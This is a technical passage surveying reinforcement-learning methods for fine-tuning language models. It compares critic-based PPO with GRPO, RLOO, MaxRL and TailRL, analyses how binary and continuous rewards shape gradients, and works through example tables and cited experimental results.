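Dropping the critic makes sense when rollouts take little enough compute to allow large batches. The strongest evidence is that GRPO matched PPO at the largest batch sizes, where PPO's critics added computation without raising accuracy even though they were pretrained and had privileged information. In Kazemnejad and colleagues' tests, critics' rankings were close to chance, which helps explain why an ordinary critic may contribute so little.

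Training can work even when every token in a long response gets the same advantage. In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue that some of the missing credit assignment happens during backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient. In a transformer, the signal from a late token flows back through attention into the network's internal state at earlier tokens. For a smooth approximation of text generation, they show that this signal equals, on average, the gradient of the value with respect to that state. In real generation, sampling is not smooth, which creates a gap between the signal and the value gradient at every token. Their bound on this gap shrinks as the policy's next-token distribution becomes more concentrated, and in pretrained models it is fairly concentrated most of the time.

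The argument relies heavily on that approximation, and there is a simpler explanation. Equal weights give the correct REINFORCE gradient on average, because a token that makes no difference appears in both good and bad responses, so its updates cancel out. This cancellation takes many rollouts, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that GRPO catches up as batches grow.

Keeping the critic makes more sense when rollouts take a lot of compute. On the terminal tasks, generating text took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time, not counting the machines that ran the commands. With a critic, training also doesn't have to wait for the slowest response in each group. Qi and colleagues compared their critic-based method, with one response per prompt, to Dr. GRPO, with 16, using the same total number of rollouts. On about 40,000 mathematics problems, the critic-based method did better in both training and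 validation. Wei and colleagues' PPO normalised advantages over each batch, which Qi and colleagues found harmful, so a better recipe might keep the critic ahead at larger batch sizes.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable outcomes. Wei and colleagues rewarded language models using answer checks and hidden tests, and used continuous scores only for simulated robots. The closest evidence on graded text is from Qi and colleagues, who report that their recipe also improved learning when the reward came from scoring responses against a rubric. Ahmadian and colleagues found that a learned baseline did slightly worse than a running average with reward-model scores. Their tests predate most of the repairs described here, so they are weak evidence about how a well-trained critic would do with a continuous score for style or quality.

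## Learning from binary rewards

An answer check or a test suite produces only one bit of information per rollout. On any one prompt, the rewards are like flips of a biased coin, so the success rate $p$ determines their distribution, including its mean, $p$, and its variance, $p(1-p)$.

The success rate also limits how much the policy can learn from a prompt. With $p$ as the baseline, a correct response has an advantage of $1-p$ and comes up with probability $p$. A wrong response has an advantage of $-p$ and comes up with probability $1-p$. The average REINFORCE gradient is therefore

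$$\nabla_\theta p = p(1-p)\,\big(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-\big),$$

where $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of correct and wrong responses. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a success rate of 0.5, about 0.05 at 0.05 or 0.95, and about 0.01 at 0.01 or 0.99. A weak gradient does little harm near 1, where the policy has almost nothing left to learn. Near 0 it is a serious problem, because these are the prompts with the most room for improvement.

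### When a whole group agrees

RLOO and GRPO learn nothing from a group whose rollouts all get the same reward, just as SCST learns nothing when its two responses tie. If each rollout succeeds with probability $p$, all $G$ rollouts in a group get the same reward with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At $p = 0.05$, this happens in 66% of groups of 8 and 44% of groups of 16, and in nearly all of those groups every rollout fails.

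| Success rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 17% | 3% | below 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

These ties don't bias RLOO, because the mixed groups compensate for them on average. But the tied rollouts are wasted, and each update is noisier because fewer prompts contribute to it.

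### Vanishing gradients

Even with unlimited rollouts and no ties, the average gradient on a hard prompt would still be small. Razin and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this result:

$$\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\| \le 6\,T\,c\,\sigma^{2/3}.$$

Here $T$ is the maximum response length, $c$ measures how much the network's outputs change when its parameters change, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward on that prompt. For a binary reward, $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The bound also covers continuous rewards. If a style classifier scores nearly all of the policy's likely responses at about 0.3, the gradient is close to zero, even if 0.3 is a poor score. For binary rewards the bound is rather loose, because it shrinks only with the cube root of $p(1-p)$, while the exact gradient shrinks with $p(1-p)$.

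The same bound applies to PPO at the first update on each batch. Later updates add a term to the bound that depends on how far the policy has moved. Adam does not solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with larger gradients still dominate.

Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using PPO on the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. The rewards were task metrics or learned reward models. In three of the datasets, many prompts had low rewards that barely varied between responses. In one of these, NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and the later change in its average reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning. This fits the theory, but poor sampling could also explain it, since a policy can't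 learn from good responses it never samples.

To rule that out, they used classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the expected gradient exactly. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example. Then they changed some examples so that the only correct label was outside that set. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning could not reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, while cross-entropy training quickly reached the maximum. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time to learn the right label grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$ with reinforcement learning and at most as fast as $\ln(1/\sigma)$ with cross-entropy. At a success rate of one in a million, those expressions are about 1,000,000 and 7.

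On NarrativeQA, PPO reached a training reward of 0.101 with its default settings. Higher learning rates gave 0.053 at best, higher sampling temperatures 0.077, and an entropy bonus 0.080, all below the default. Starting with supervised fine-tuning raised the reward to 0.537. A shorter supervised phase, with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the training steps, gave 96% of the final reward reached with the full phase.

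GPT-2 and T5-base often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so a few examples of the task could help a lot. A current model usually responds to a mathematics problem by attempting to solve it, so a low success rate is more likely to mean that the problem is hard for the model, and a short supervised phase may help less.

### Larger groups, discarded groups and selected prompts

Larger groups make ties rarer, but a fixed budget of rollouts then covers fewer prompts. Suppose every prompt has a success rate of 0.05 and the budget is 1,024 rollouts. Groups of 8 cover 128 prompts, of which about 43 give mixed results. Groups of 16 cover 64 prompts, of which about 36 give mixed results. Both produce about 51 correct responses. Larger groups therefore help most when prompts are scarce, or when the method uses the extra rollouts to change what it optimises.

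Another remedy, which ByteDance's *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls *dynamic sampling*, is to discard groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong. The algorithm samples 16 responses per prompt and continues with new prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups, which contain both correct and wrong responses. At a success rate of 0.05, it needs an average of about 29 responses to obtain each mixed group of 16. At 0.01, it needs about 108.

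Dynamic sampling gave the largest improvement of the changes that the developers made to GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 mathematics problems and added one change at a time:

| Training method | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + no update from responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + looser upper clip limit | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for excessive length | 41 |
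| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

The table is cumulative, so it does not show what dynamic sampling would do for plain GRPO, or how much of the 8-point gain depends on the other changes. The share of prompts that the model always answered correctly grew during training, so ordinary batches would have contained fewer and fewer useful prompts. The developers found that the extra sampling did not greatly affect total training time, because the model needed fewer steps. When generation has to finish before training continues, most of the waiting is for the slowest responses anyway.

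With a fixed group size, very hard and very easy prompts rarely produce groups with both correct and incorrect responses, so training favours a narrow band of medium-difficulty prompts. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, criticise dynamic sampling for this preference, but the groups it discards would have contributed nothing to the policy gradient anyway. They propose adapting the amount of sampling to each prompt, so that hard prompts have a better chance of producing a correct response, and note that this can be combined with DAPO's method. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's sampling and increases the advantages of correct responses to hard prompts, a change of fewer than 30 lines of code.

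Developers can also deliberately favour medium-difficulty prompts, because these have the largest gradients and rarely produce ties. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of this idea in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. They multiplied each prompt's RLOO-style update by $p(1-p)$, estimated from the group. This did worse than their method, MaxRL, which favours hard prompts. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, the model with medium-difficulty weighting needed 12.6 to 29.0 times as many samples per problem to match MaxRL's chance of finding a correct answer. But reweighting is a harsh test of prompt selection, because it still generates rollouts for every prompt, whereas a selection rule would generate them only for the chosen ones.

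### How much each prompt counts

With a binary reward, the methods in this section differ mainly in how they weight prompts of different difficulty. Their average update on a prompt has the form $w(p)\,\nabla_\theta p$, where $p$ is the success rate on that prompt and the weight $w$ depends only on $p$.

Maximising the expected reward gives $w = 1$. GRPO divides by the reward's standard deviation, which gives $w = 1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a large group. *Maximum likelihood* maximises $\log p$, which gives $w = 1/p$ because $\nabla_\theta \log p = \nabla_\theta p / p$. Cross-entropy training of a classifier is maximum likelihood, which explains why it succeeded in Razin and colleagues' experiments where reinforcement learning stalled.

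| Objective | $w(p)$ | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward (RLOO) | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 4.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Maximum likelihood | $1/p$ | 20 | 2.0 | 1.05 |

GRPO gives equal weight to a prompt that the policy nearly always gets wrong and one that it nearly always gets right. In groups of 16 responses, ties, where every response gets the same reward, reduce the average weight for both prompts from 4.6 to about 3.3.

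These weights multiply a gradient that is itself small near 0 and 1. To see the combined effect, suppose that one adjustable number, the log-odds of success, controls $p$. The derivative of $p$ is then exactly $p(1-p)$, and the total push on that number is:

| Objective | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward (RLOO) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| GRPO | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
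| Maximum likelihood | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Of the three, only maximum likelihood produces its largest gradients on prompts that the policy usually gets wrong. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces the vanishing-gradient problem but does not eliminate it.

### MaxRL: maximum likelihood from sampled responses

A classifier can compute the probability of the right label directly. A language model can't do the same for a mathematics problem, because the probability of a correct answer is a sum over every possible chain of reasoning that leads to it. Tajwar and colleagues' method estimates the gradient of $\log p$ from rollouts. It starts from the series

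$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The quantity $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ rollouts all fail, or one minus *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of them succeeds. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k = \big(1 + (1-p) + (1-p)^2 + \dots\big)\,\nabla_\theta p.$$

The first term is the ordinary expected-reward gradient. At a success rate of 0.95, the series in brackets is $1 + 0.05 + 0.0025 + \dots$, so the first term is nearly the whole sum. At 0.05, the series is $1 + 0.95 + 0.90 + \dots$, which adds up to 20, so the first term is a poor approximation.

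A group of $G$ rollouts is enough to estimate the first $G$ terms without bias. If $m$ of the responses are correct, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

or zero if $m = 0$. REINFORCE without a baseline uses the same sum but divides by $G$. The proof is short. When at least one response is correct, the correct ones are random draws from the policy's correct responses, and their average gradient is $\nabla_\theta \log p$ in expectation. At least one is correct with probability $1-(1-p)^G$. The average weight on $\nabla_\theta p$ is therefore

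$$w(p) = \frac{1-(1-p)^G}{p},$$

which is exactly the sum of the first $G$ terms in the series. With RLOO, more rollouts only make the estimate of a fixed objective less noisy. With MaxRL, they also bring the objective closer to maximum likelihood.

REINFORCE amounts to weighted cross-entropy training on the model's own text, so this estimate amounts to cross-entropy training on the model's own correct responses. Each prompt gets the same total weight whether it has one correct response or fifteen.

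To reduce variance, the practical version also subtracts the average gradient of all the responses in the group. It skips groups with no correct responses, which lowers the number of terms from $G$ to $G-1$. The resulting advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\bar r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward. It differs from GRPO's only in dividing by the mean instead of the standard deviation. The table shows the advantages of a correct and a wrong response in a group of 16.

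| Correct responses | Mean subtracted only | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | +0.94, −0.06 | +3.87, −0.26 | +15, −1 |
| 8 of 16 | +0.50, −0.50 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| 15 of 16 | +0.06, −0.94 | +0.26, −3.87 | +0.07, −1 |

MaxRL's average weight at a success rate of 0.05 is 10.7 in groups of 16, about half the maximum-likelihood weight of 20. MaxRL still learns nothing from a group without a correct response. If the success rate is 0.001, 98% of groups of 16 have no correct response, so the policy needs another way to find its first correct responses.

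### MaxRL against GRPO and RLOO

Tajwar and colleagues compared the methods using one update per batch of fresh rollouts, so clipping had no effect. In the language-model runs, they also omitted the KL penalty and, by default, the entropy bonus. These tests isolate the effect of the weighting unusually well because the main difference between the methods is the divisor.

Tajwar and colleagues first used a task where exact maximum likelihood is possible: classifying ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. The network starts from random parameters, so its initial success rate is about 0.1%. REINFORCE made almost no progress however many labels it sampled per image. GRPO improved with more samples but did worse than MaxRL, which approached the results of cross-entropy training with at least 1,024 samples. As in the log-odds table, the gradients were largest on hard images for MaxRL and cross-entropy,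 and on medium-difficulty images for GRPO. Tajwar and colleagues caution that starting from scratch may explain why REINFORCE learned almost nothing.

The next test was finding a path through a maze, using a 3-million-parameter transformer and a million mazes. A short supervised phase first trained the model to solve some of them. RLOO with 128 rollouts per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16. Another experiment tested learning from scarce data, using a 360-million-parameter model trained for 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The table shows the results with 128 rollouts per prompt. The maze figures come from a longer run with smaller batches.

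| Method | Mazes, pass@1 (%) | Mazes, pass@256 (%) | GSM8K, pass@1 (%) | GSM8K, pass@1024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | n/a | n/a | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 47.2 | 54.0 | 31.1 | 51.6 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

MaxRL beat PKPO on pass@16, the measure PKPO directly maximises, by 92.2% to 76.7% on mazes and 60.3% to 53.6% on GSM8K. On GSM8K, MaxRL's lead over GRPO grew from 3.9 points with one attempt to nearly 35 points with 1,024, so its main benefit there was solving more problems at least occasionally. GRPO and RLOO scored low on pass@1024 partly because their responses became less varied.

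The gains at pass@1 were smaller with larger models. Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1 on four benchmarks. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO models for the same chance of success. Without a verifier, the answer can be chosen by taking the most common one among thousands of samples. With this method, the 4B model scored 14.0% after MaxRL training and 7.0% after GRPO training on BeyondAIME, a competition-style benchmark, but the difference on AIME 2025 was only one question out of 30.

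MaxRL gives more weight than GRPO to hard prompts and less to easy ones. A comparison with a weighting proportional to $1/\sqrt{p}$ helps separate these effects, because this weighting treats hard prompts much as GRPO does but without GRPO's extra weight on easy ones. MaxRL outperformed it by about 20 points at pass@2048 on GSM8K. The lower weight on easy prompts therefore cannot explain the whole gain, and the stronger emphasis on hard prompts seems to account for a good part of it.

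### How far to go in favouring hard prompts

Maximum likelihood is not the most extreme choice. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, studies the weights

$$w(p) = p^{-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma = 0$ gives expected reward, $\gamma = 1$ gives maximum likelihood, and larger values favour hard prompts even more. Like MaxRL, each member of the family has a version that a finite group can estimate without bias. The estimate is the average gradient of the $m$ correct responses, multiplied by

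$$\alpha_m = \frac{\Gamma(G+\gamma)}{\Gamma(G+1)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(m+1)}{\Gamma(m+\gamma)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For a group of 16, the multipliers are:

| $\gamma$ | 1 correct | 8 correct | 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected reward) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 1 (MaxRL) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 1.9 | 1 |

When $\gamma$ exceeds 1, a group with one correct response produces a larger update than a group with many. Zheng shows that this makes the gradient noisier. On a given prompt, the estimate's total variance is

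$$\operatorname{Var}(\alpha_m)\,\|\bar h\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\alpha_m^2}{m}\right] V,$$

where $\bar h$ and $V$ are the mean and total variance of the log-probability gradients of correct responses, and groups with no correct responses count as zero. The first term comes from the random number of successes, and the second from which correct responses happen to come up. In a group with one success, $\alpha_m^2/m$ is 0.004 for expected reward, 1 for MaxRL and 72 for $\gamma = 2$. A single lucky response, perhaps with poor reasoning, then has a very large influence.

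Zheng also argues that the best weighting depends on the evaluation metric and the length of training. If the goal is average pass@1, the expected-reward gradient is by definition the direction of fastest immediate improvement, so any other weighting gives up some immediate progress for possible gains later. Tajwar and colleagues' GSM8K runs fit this argument. RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes over the data, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30, so a short training run could have favoured the simpler objective.

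Zheng supports these arguments with derivations and illustrative curves, not training runs. MaxRL outperformed the $1/\sqrt{p}$ weighting, which is the case $\gamma = 0.5$, so the available evidence favours $\gamma = 1$ over $\gamma = 0.5$. It does not show whether a value above 1 would be better.

Verifier errors are another reason for caution. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers. About 1% of accepted responses are then wrong when the true success rate is 0.5, and 16% are wrong when it is 0.05. If the policy cannot solve a problem at all, every accepted response is wrong, and a group of 16 responses has a 15% chance of containing at least one accepted response. If there is exactly one, its advantage is 3.9 with GRPO and 15 with MaxRL, so MaxRL reinforces the error more strongly.

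Wrongly rejecting a correct answer has the opposite effect. If a verifier rejects one response in a group of 16 correct ones, that response has an advantage of −3.9 with GRPO and only −1 with MaxRL. To avoid such rejections, DAPO rewrote its problems so that every answer was an integer, which a program can check easily. It also stopped penalising responses that reached the length limit, since their reasoning might have been sound, and this second change raised GRPO's AIME accuracy from 30% to 36%.

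## Learning from continuous scores of style and quality

No simple program can check whether a reply is formal or a story is vivid, and both qualities come in degrees, so the reward for them is usually a continuous score from another model. Unlike a binary reward, this score has a scale and can have extreme values, and both affect what the policy learns.

### Where the scores come from

A style classifier trained on labelled text outputs a log-odds value, which can be any real number. A sigmoid function converts this value into the probability that a passage has the style. Developers can use either the log-odds or the probability as the reward. The other common source of continuous scores is a reward model, whose scores have no natural unit.

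In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used PPO to train a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters to continue short book excerpts in a "positive and happy" or a "vividly descriptive" way. People found it hard to rate text consistently on a numerical scale, so labelers picked the best of four continuations, and the reward model learned to predict their choices. For sentiment, they also trained a version using a classifier's log-odds that a text was a positive Amazon review as the reward.

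The table shows how often labelers preferred the model trained on 5,000 human comparisons. Each figure covers 1,024 excerpts, and three labelers voted on each excerpt.

| Compared with | Sentiment | Descriptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| The model before reinforcement learning | 88% | 86% |
| A model trained on the review classifier | 77% | n/a |
| A model trained on 20,000 comparisons | 48% | 47% |
| A model whose reward model kept learning during training | 50% | 48% |

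A few thousand comparisons were enough for these styles, and more made no clear difference. The review classifier's lower result makes sense, because praise for a product is different from a happy scene in a novel. The labels were noisy. When choosing among four continuations by sentiment, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the hired labelers only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The same labeling company supplied the final judgments, so the 88% partly measures how well the model learned those labelers' habits.

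More recent work often uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. Before training in *RankBuffer* (2026), a language model wrote three to five criteria for each prompt, each with a weight from 1 to 5. During training in *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), a second model judged each response against each criterion. A simple way to turn those judgments into a reward is to add up the weights of the criteria the response meets and divide by the total weight. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets the first and last criteria scores 0.7. Three yes-or-no criteria allow at most eight different scores, so rubric scores tie more often than a classifier's.

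### What the scale does

If the reward is a classifier's probability, it *saturates* once most responses score near 1, so it hardly varies and the gradient becomes very small. When the probability that a text is formal rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the log-odds rise by 2.2. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to the probability but 2.3 to the log-odds. A log-odds reward therefore keeps rising as text becomes more extreme, where the classifier has seen few examples and its output is less reliable.

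GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so it magnifies small score differences even when the scores have saturated. In the "7 × 8" example, formality scores of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 gave advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 0.800, 0.801, 0.802 and 0.803 would give the same advantages. If an extra comma can move the classifier's output by 0.001, GRPO trains the policy on commas as strongly as on real differences in formality. Subtracting the mean alone would give advantages between −0.0015 and +0.0015, so the group would barely affect the update. A binary reward avoids this problem because, apart from verifier errors, the rewards in a group are either all equal or reflect a real difference.

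Rescaling the reward the same way on every prompt, as Ziegler and colleagues did, is safer because it multiplies all differences in reward by the same factor.

Outliers cause a different problem. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to buy stock for a simulated produce wholesaler over a 90-day quarter. For each group, the model played four continuations from the same saved morning late in the quarter through to its end. One training recipe used RLOO with profit in dollars as the reward. If a continuation crashed, for instance because of a malformed command, its reward was −$65,000.

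The other recipe gave a reward of 1 to a continuation that finished and made more profit than an archived run from the same morning, and 0 otherwise. It computed advantages as in MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward. The table shows an invented group in which the archived run lost $3,500. The dollar columns are in thousands of dollars, except for GRPO's advantages, which have no unit.

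| Continuation | Profit | RLOO | GRPO | Binary reward | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the archived run | −3 | +22.3 | +0.64 | 1 | +3 |
| Slightly worse | −4 | +21.0 | +0.60 | 0 | −1 |
| Much worse | −7 | +17.0 | +0.49 | 0 | −1 |
| Crashed | −65 | −60.3 | −1.73 | 0 | −1 |

One crash lowers the baseline so much that RLOO strongly reinforces all three surviving runs, including the one that lost twice as much as the archived run. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the advantages but leaves those of the survivors nearly equal. In the real training, survivors in a group with a crash had an average advantage of +15.32, even when they trailed the archived run by more than $3,000.

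Over four updates on the same starting states, the share of continuations that finished fell from 100% to 69% (11 of 16) with dollar rewards, compared with 94% (15 of 16) for the binary recipe. Bansal and colleagues suggest that many finished runs were long-winded and had narrowly avoided a timeout, and that reinforcing them made such runs more common. This is plausible but not certain, because the crashed runs also had large negative advantages, which should have discouraged crashing. The recipes also differ in both reward and advantage formula, so the experiment can't show how much the binary reward contributed. A milder penalty for crashing might have been enough.

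### The same task with both kinds of reward

Turning a score into a pass or a fail discards information, and the loss depends on the pass mark. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and the policy's gradient has a weak linear relationship with the score. If a fraction $p$ of responses pass, the squared correlation between the score and the pass/fail result is

$$\rho^2 = \frac{\varphi(z)^2}{p(1-p)},$$

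where $z$ is the pass mark in standard deviations above the mean and $\varphi$ is the normal density. The binary reward then needs about $1/\rho^2$ times as many rollouts for an equally accurate gradient direction.

| Share of responses that pass | $\rho^2$ | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 0.34 | 2.9 times |
| 1% | 0.07 | 14 times |

Replacing the score with pass or fail therefore loses little information when the pass mark is near the middle, but a lot when the policy rarely reaches it. This calculation assumes that every difference in score is meaningful. Noise and outliers reduce the score's advantage, and enough of either can make the binary reward better.

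One such reversal involved style classifiers. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024) trained Llama-2 7B with PPO to continue short prompts in a negative, informal style. The reward combined scores from a sentiment classifier and a formality classifier. The researchers tried the classifiers' probabilities, their raw outputs, and a binary version worth +1 if the probability was at least 0.5 and −1 otherwise. They also tried probabilities after *calibration*, which adjusts a classifier so that its confidence matches how often it is right, and a dynamic scheme that weighted each classifier by the size of its loss gradient.

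| Reward | Texts with both styles (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.1 | n/a |
| Probabilities | 38.50 | 76.63 |
| Calibrated probabilities | 19.04 | 73.48 |
| Raw outputs | 52.65 | 98.86 |
| Binary | 56.80 | 32.34 |
| Dynamic weighting | 60.25 | 31.46 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, so lower values usually mean more natural writing. The binary reward beat both plain continuous versions on style and perplexity. De Langis and colleagues think uncertain classifier outputs made the continuous rewards noisy. They also point out that when the reward is a sum of scores, the policy can get stuck improving only the easier style.

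The style evaluation somewhat favours the binary reward, because it counted how many texts the same classifiers assigned to the target style, which is nearly what the binary reward trained the model to maximise. The perplexity result doesn't have this problem, but repetitive text can have low perplexity, and the binary model repeated word pairs more often than the raw-output model (a rate of 0.28 against 0.16). Dynamic weighting, which is continuous, had both low perplexity and little repetition. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using raw classifier outputs than against continuous rewards in general.

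Tasks where success is very rare gave the opposite result. Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, trained two sizes of GPT-2 on five small tasks, such as naming the antonym of a word or copying a sentence. GPT-4o-mini wrote a reference answer for each prompt. The continuous reward was the cosine similarity between the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of the reference and GPT-2's answer. The binary reward depended on whether the answer passed a task-specific check, usually for an exact match.

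After 100,000 rollouts per task, the binary reward was still close to zero on all five tasks. The similarity reward rose on all of them, reaching about 0.7 to 0.8 on antonyms, for example. But Plashchinsky plots each run on its own reward and reports no common measure of accuracy. A wrong answer can be close to the right one in meaning, so we can't tell from a similarity of 0.7 how many antonyms were correct. Plashchinsky also ran PPO without its usual clipping. The experiment shows that a binary reward fails when the policy almost never earns it, but it did not test a simpler remedy, supervised training on the reference answers.

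*BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward on larger models and used common tests. The training task was to reason about the next word of a story. In BOW's method, the policy describes what kinds of words could plausibly come next, and a frozen language model reads only that description and predicts the word. The reward is the probability that the frozen model gives to the actual next word. In the binary baseline, the policy reasons and then names one word, and the reward is 1 if its first token exactly matches that of the actual next word. The table gives average accuracy on ten reasoning benchmarks.

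| Training | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 67.1 |
| Binary reward | 66.4 | 61.5 |
| Probability reward | 69.7 | 68.2 |

The probability reward roughly preserved the models' abilities, while the binary reward damaged them. The two differed little at predicting the next word. Across five benchmarks converted to next-word prediction, the binary reward averaged 78.6% with Qwen and 75.3% with Llama, and the probability reward with an extra term for breadth averaged 77.7% and 76.6%. The methods also differ in what the policy has to write and in which model makes the final prediction, so the gap on reasoning benchmarks may come from the output format. Another experiment tested the reward's shape more directly by changing the frozen model's settings to make its probabilities more concentrated. This moved the reward closer to all-or-nothing and raised the Qwen average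 by 1.2 points.

Another way to make a reward binary is to choose a pass mark on an exact continuous measure. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a task where the model draws a box around an object in a photograph and is scored on how much the box overlaps with the correct one. A policy trained on a single pass mark can do well at that mark but poorly at stricter ones, because every box that passes gets the same reward.

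These experiments favour a continuous score when full success is rare or when further improvement still matters after a response has passed. They favour a binary reward when small differences in the score are mostly noise or when a few extreme values would dominate the baseline. None of them changes only the shape of the reward for a current model writing long text, so they are weak evidence of how large either benefit would be in that setting.

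### TailRL: one score, many pass marks

Ramasubramanian and colleagues' own method, TailRL, avoids choosing a pass mark by using all of them. For a reward between 0 and 1, let $p(\tau)$ be the probability that a rollout scores above the threshold $\tau$. The expected reward is the area under this curve:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \int_0^1 p(\tau)\, d\tau.$$

TailRL instead maximises the average logarithm of the same probabilities:

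$$J_{\text{TailRL}} = \int_0^1 \log p(\tau)\, d\tau, \qquad \nabla_\theta J_{\text{TailRL}} = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{p(\tau)}\, \nabla_\theta p(\tau)\, d\tau.$$

TailRL applies MaxRL's objective at every reward threshold. A threshold that 2% of rollouts exceed gets a weight of 50, and one that nearly all exceed gets a weight of about 1. With a binary reward, every threshold below 1 splits the rollouts into the same successes and failures, so TailRL reduces to MaxRL.

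The objective also has a connection with sampling several responses and keeping the best. If Best-of-$k$ is the expected highest score among $k$ rollouts, then

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{TailRL}} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla_\theta\, \text{Best-of-}k.$$

As with MaxRL, a group of $N$ rollouts can estimate the first $N$ terms without bias, so no threshold gets a weight above $N$.

To compute the estimate, one unit of credit at each threshold goes in equal shares to the rollouts that score above it. Each rollout adds up its shares over all the thresholds below its score. With the rewards sorted from lowest to highest, and both $r_{(0)}$ and $\omega_{(0)}$ equal to 0, the weights are

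$$\omega_{(i)} = \omega_{(i-1)} + \frac{r_{(i)} - r_{(i-1)}}{N-i+1}.$$

In a group with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, all three rollouts share the credit between 0 and 0.2, which gives each 0.067. The upper two share the credit between 0.2 and 0.5, which adds 0.15 to each. The best rollout alone gets the remaining 0.4. The last step, as in MaxRL, is to subtract the mean of 0.3. The values in the table are also multiplied by the group size, which puts them on the same scale as ordinary advantages.

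| Reward | TailRL weight | TailRL advantage | Mean subtracted only | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.067 | −0.70 | −0.33 | −1.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.217 | −0.25 | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.617 | +0.95 | +0.37 | +1.28 |

Mean-centring and GRPO produce advantages in the same proportions, because GRPO only divides every mean-centred advantage by the same number. Both give the middle response an advantage close to zero. TailRL pushes the middle response down about a quarter as strongly as it pushes the best one up.

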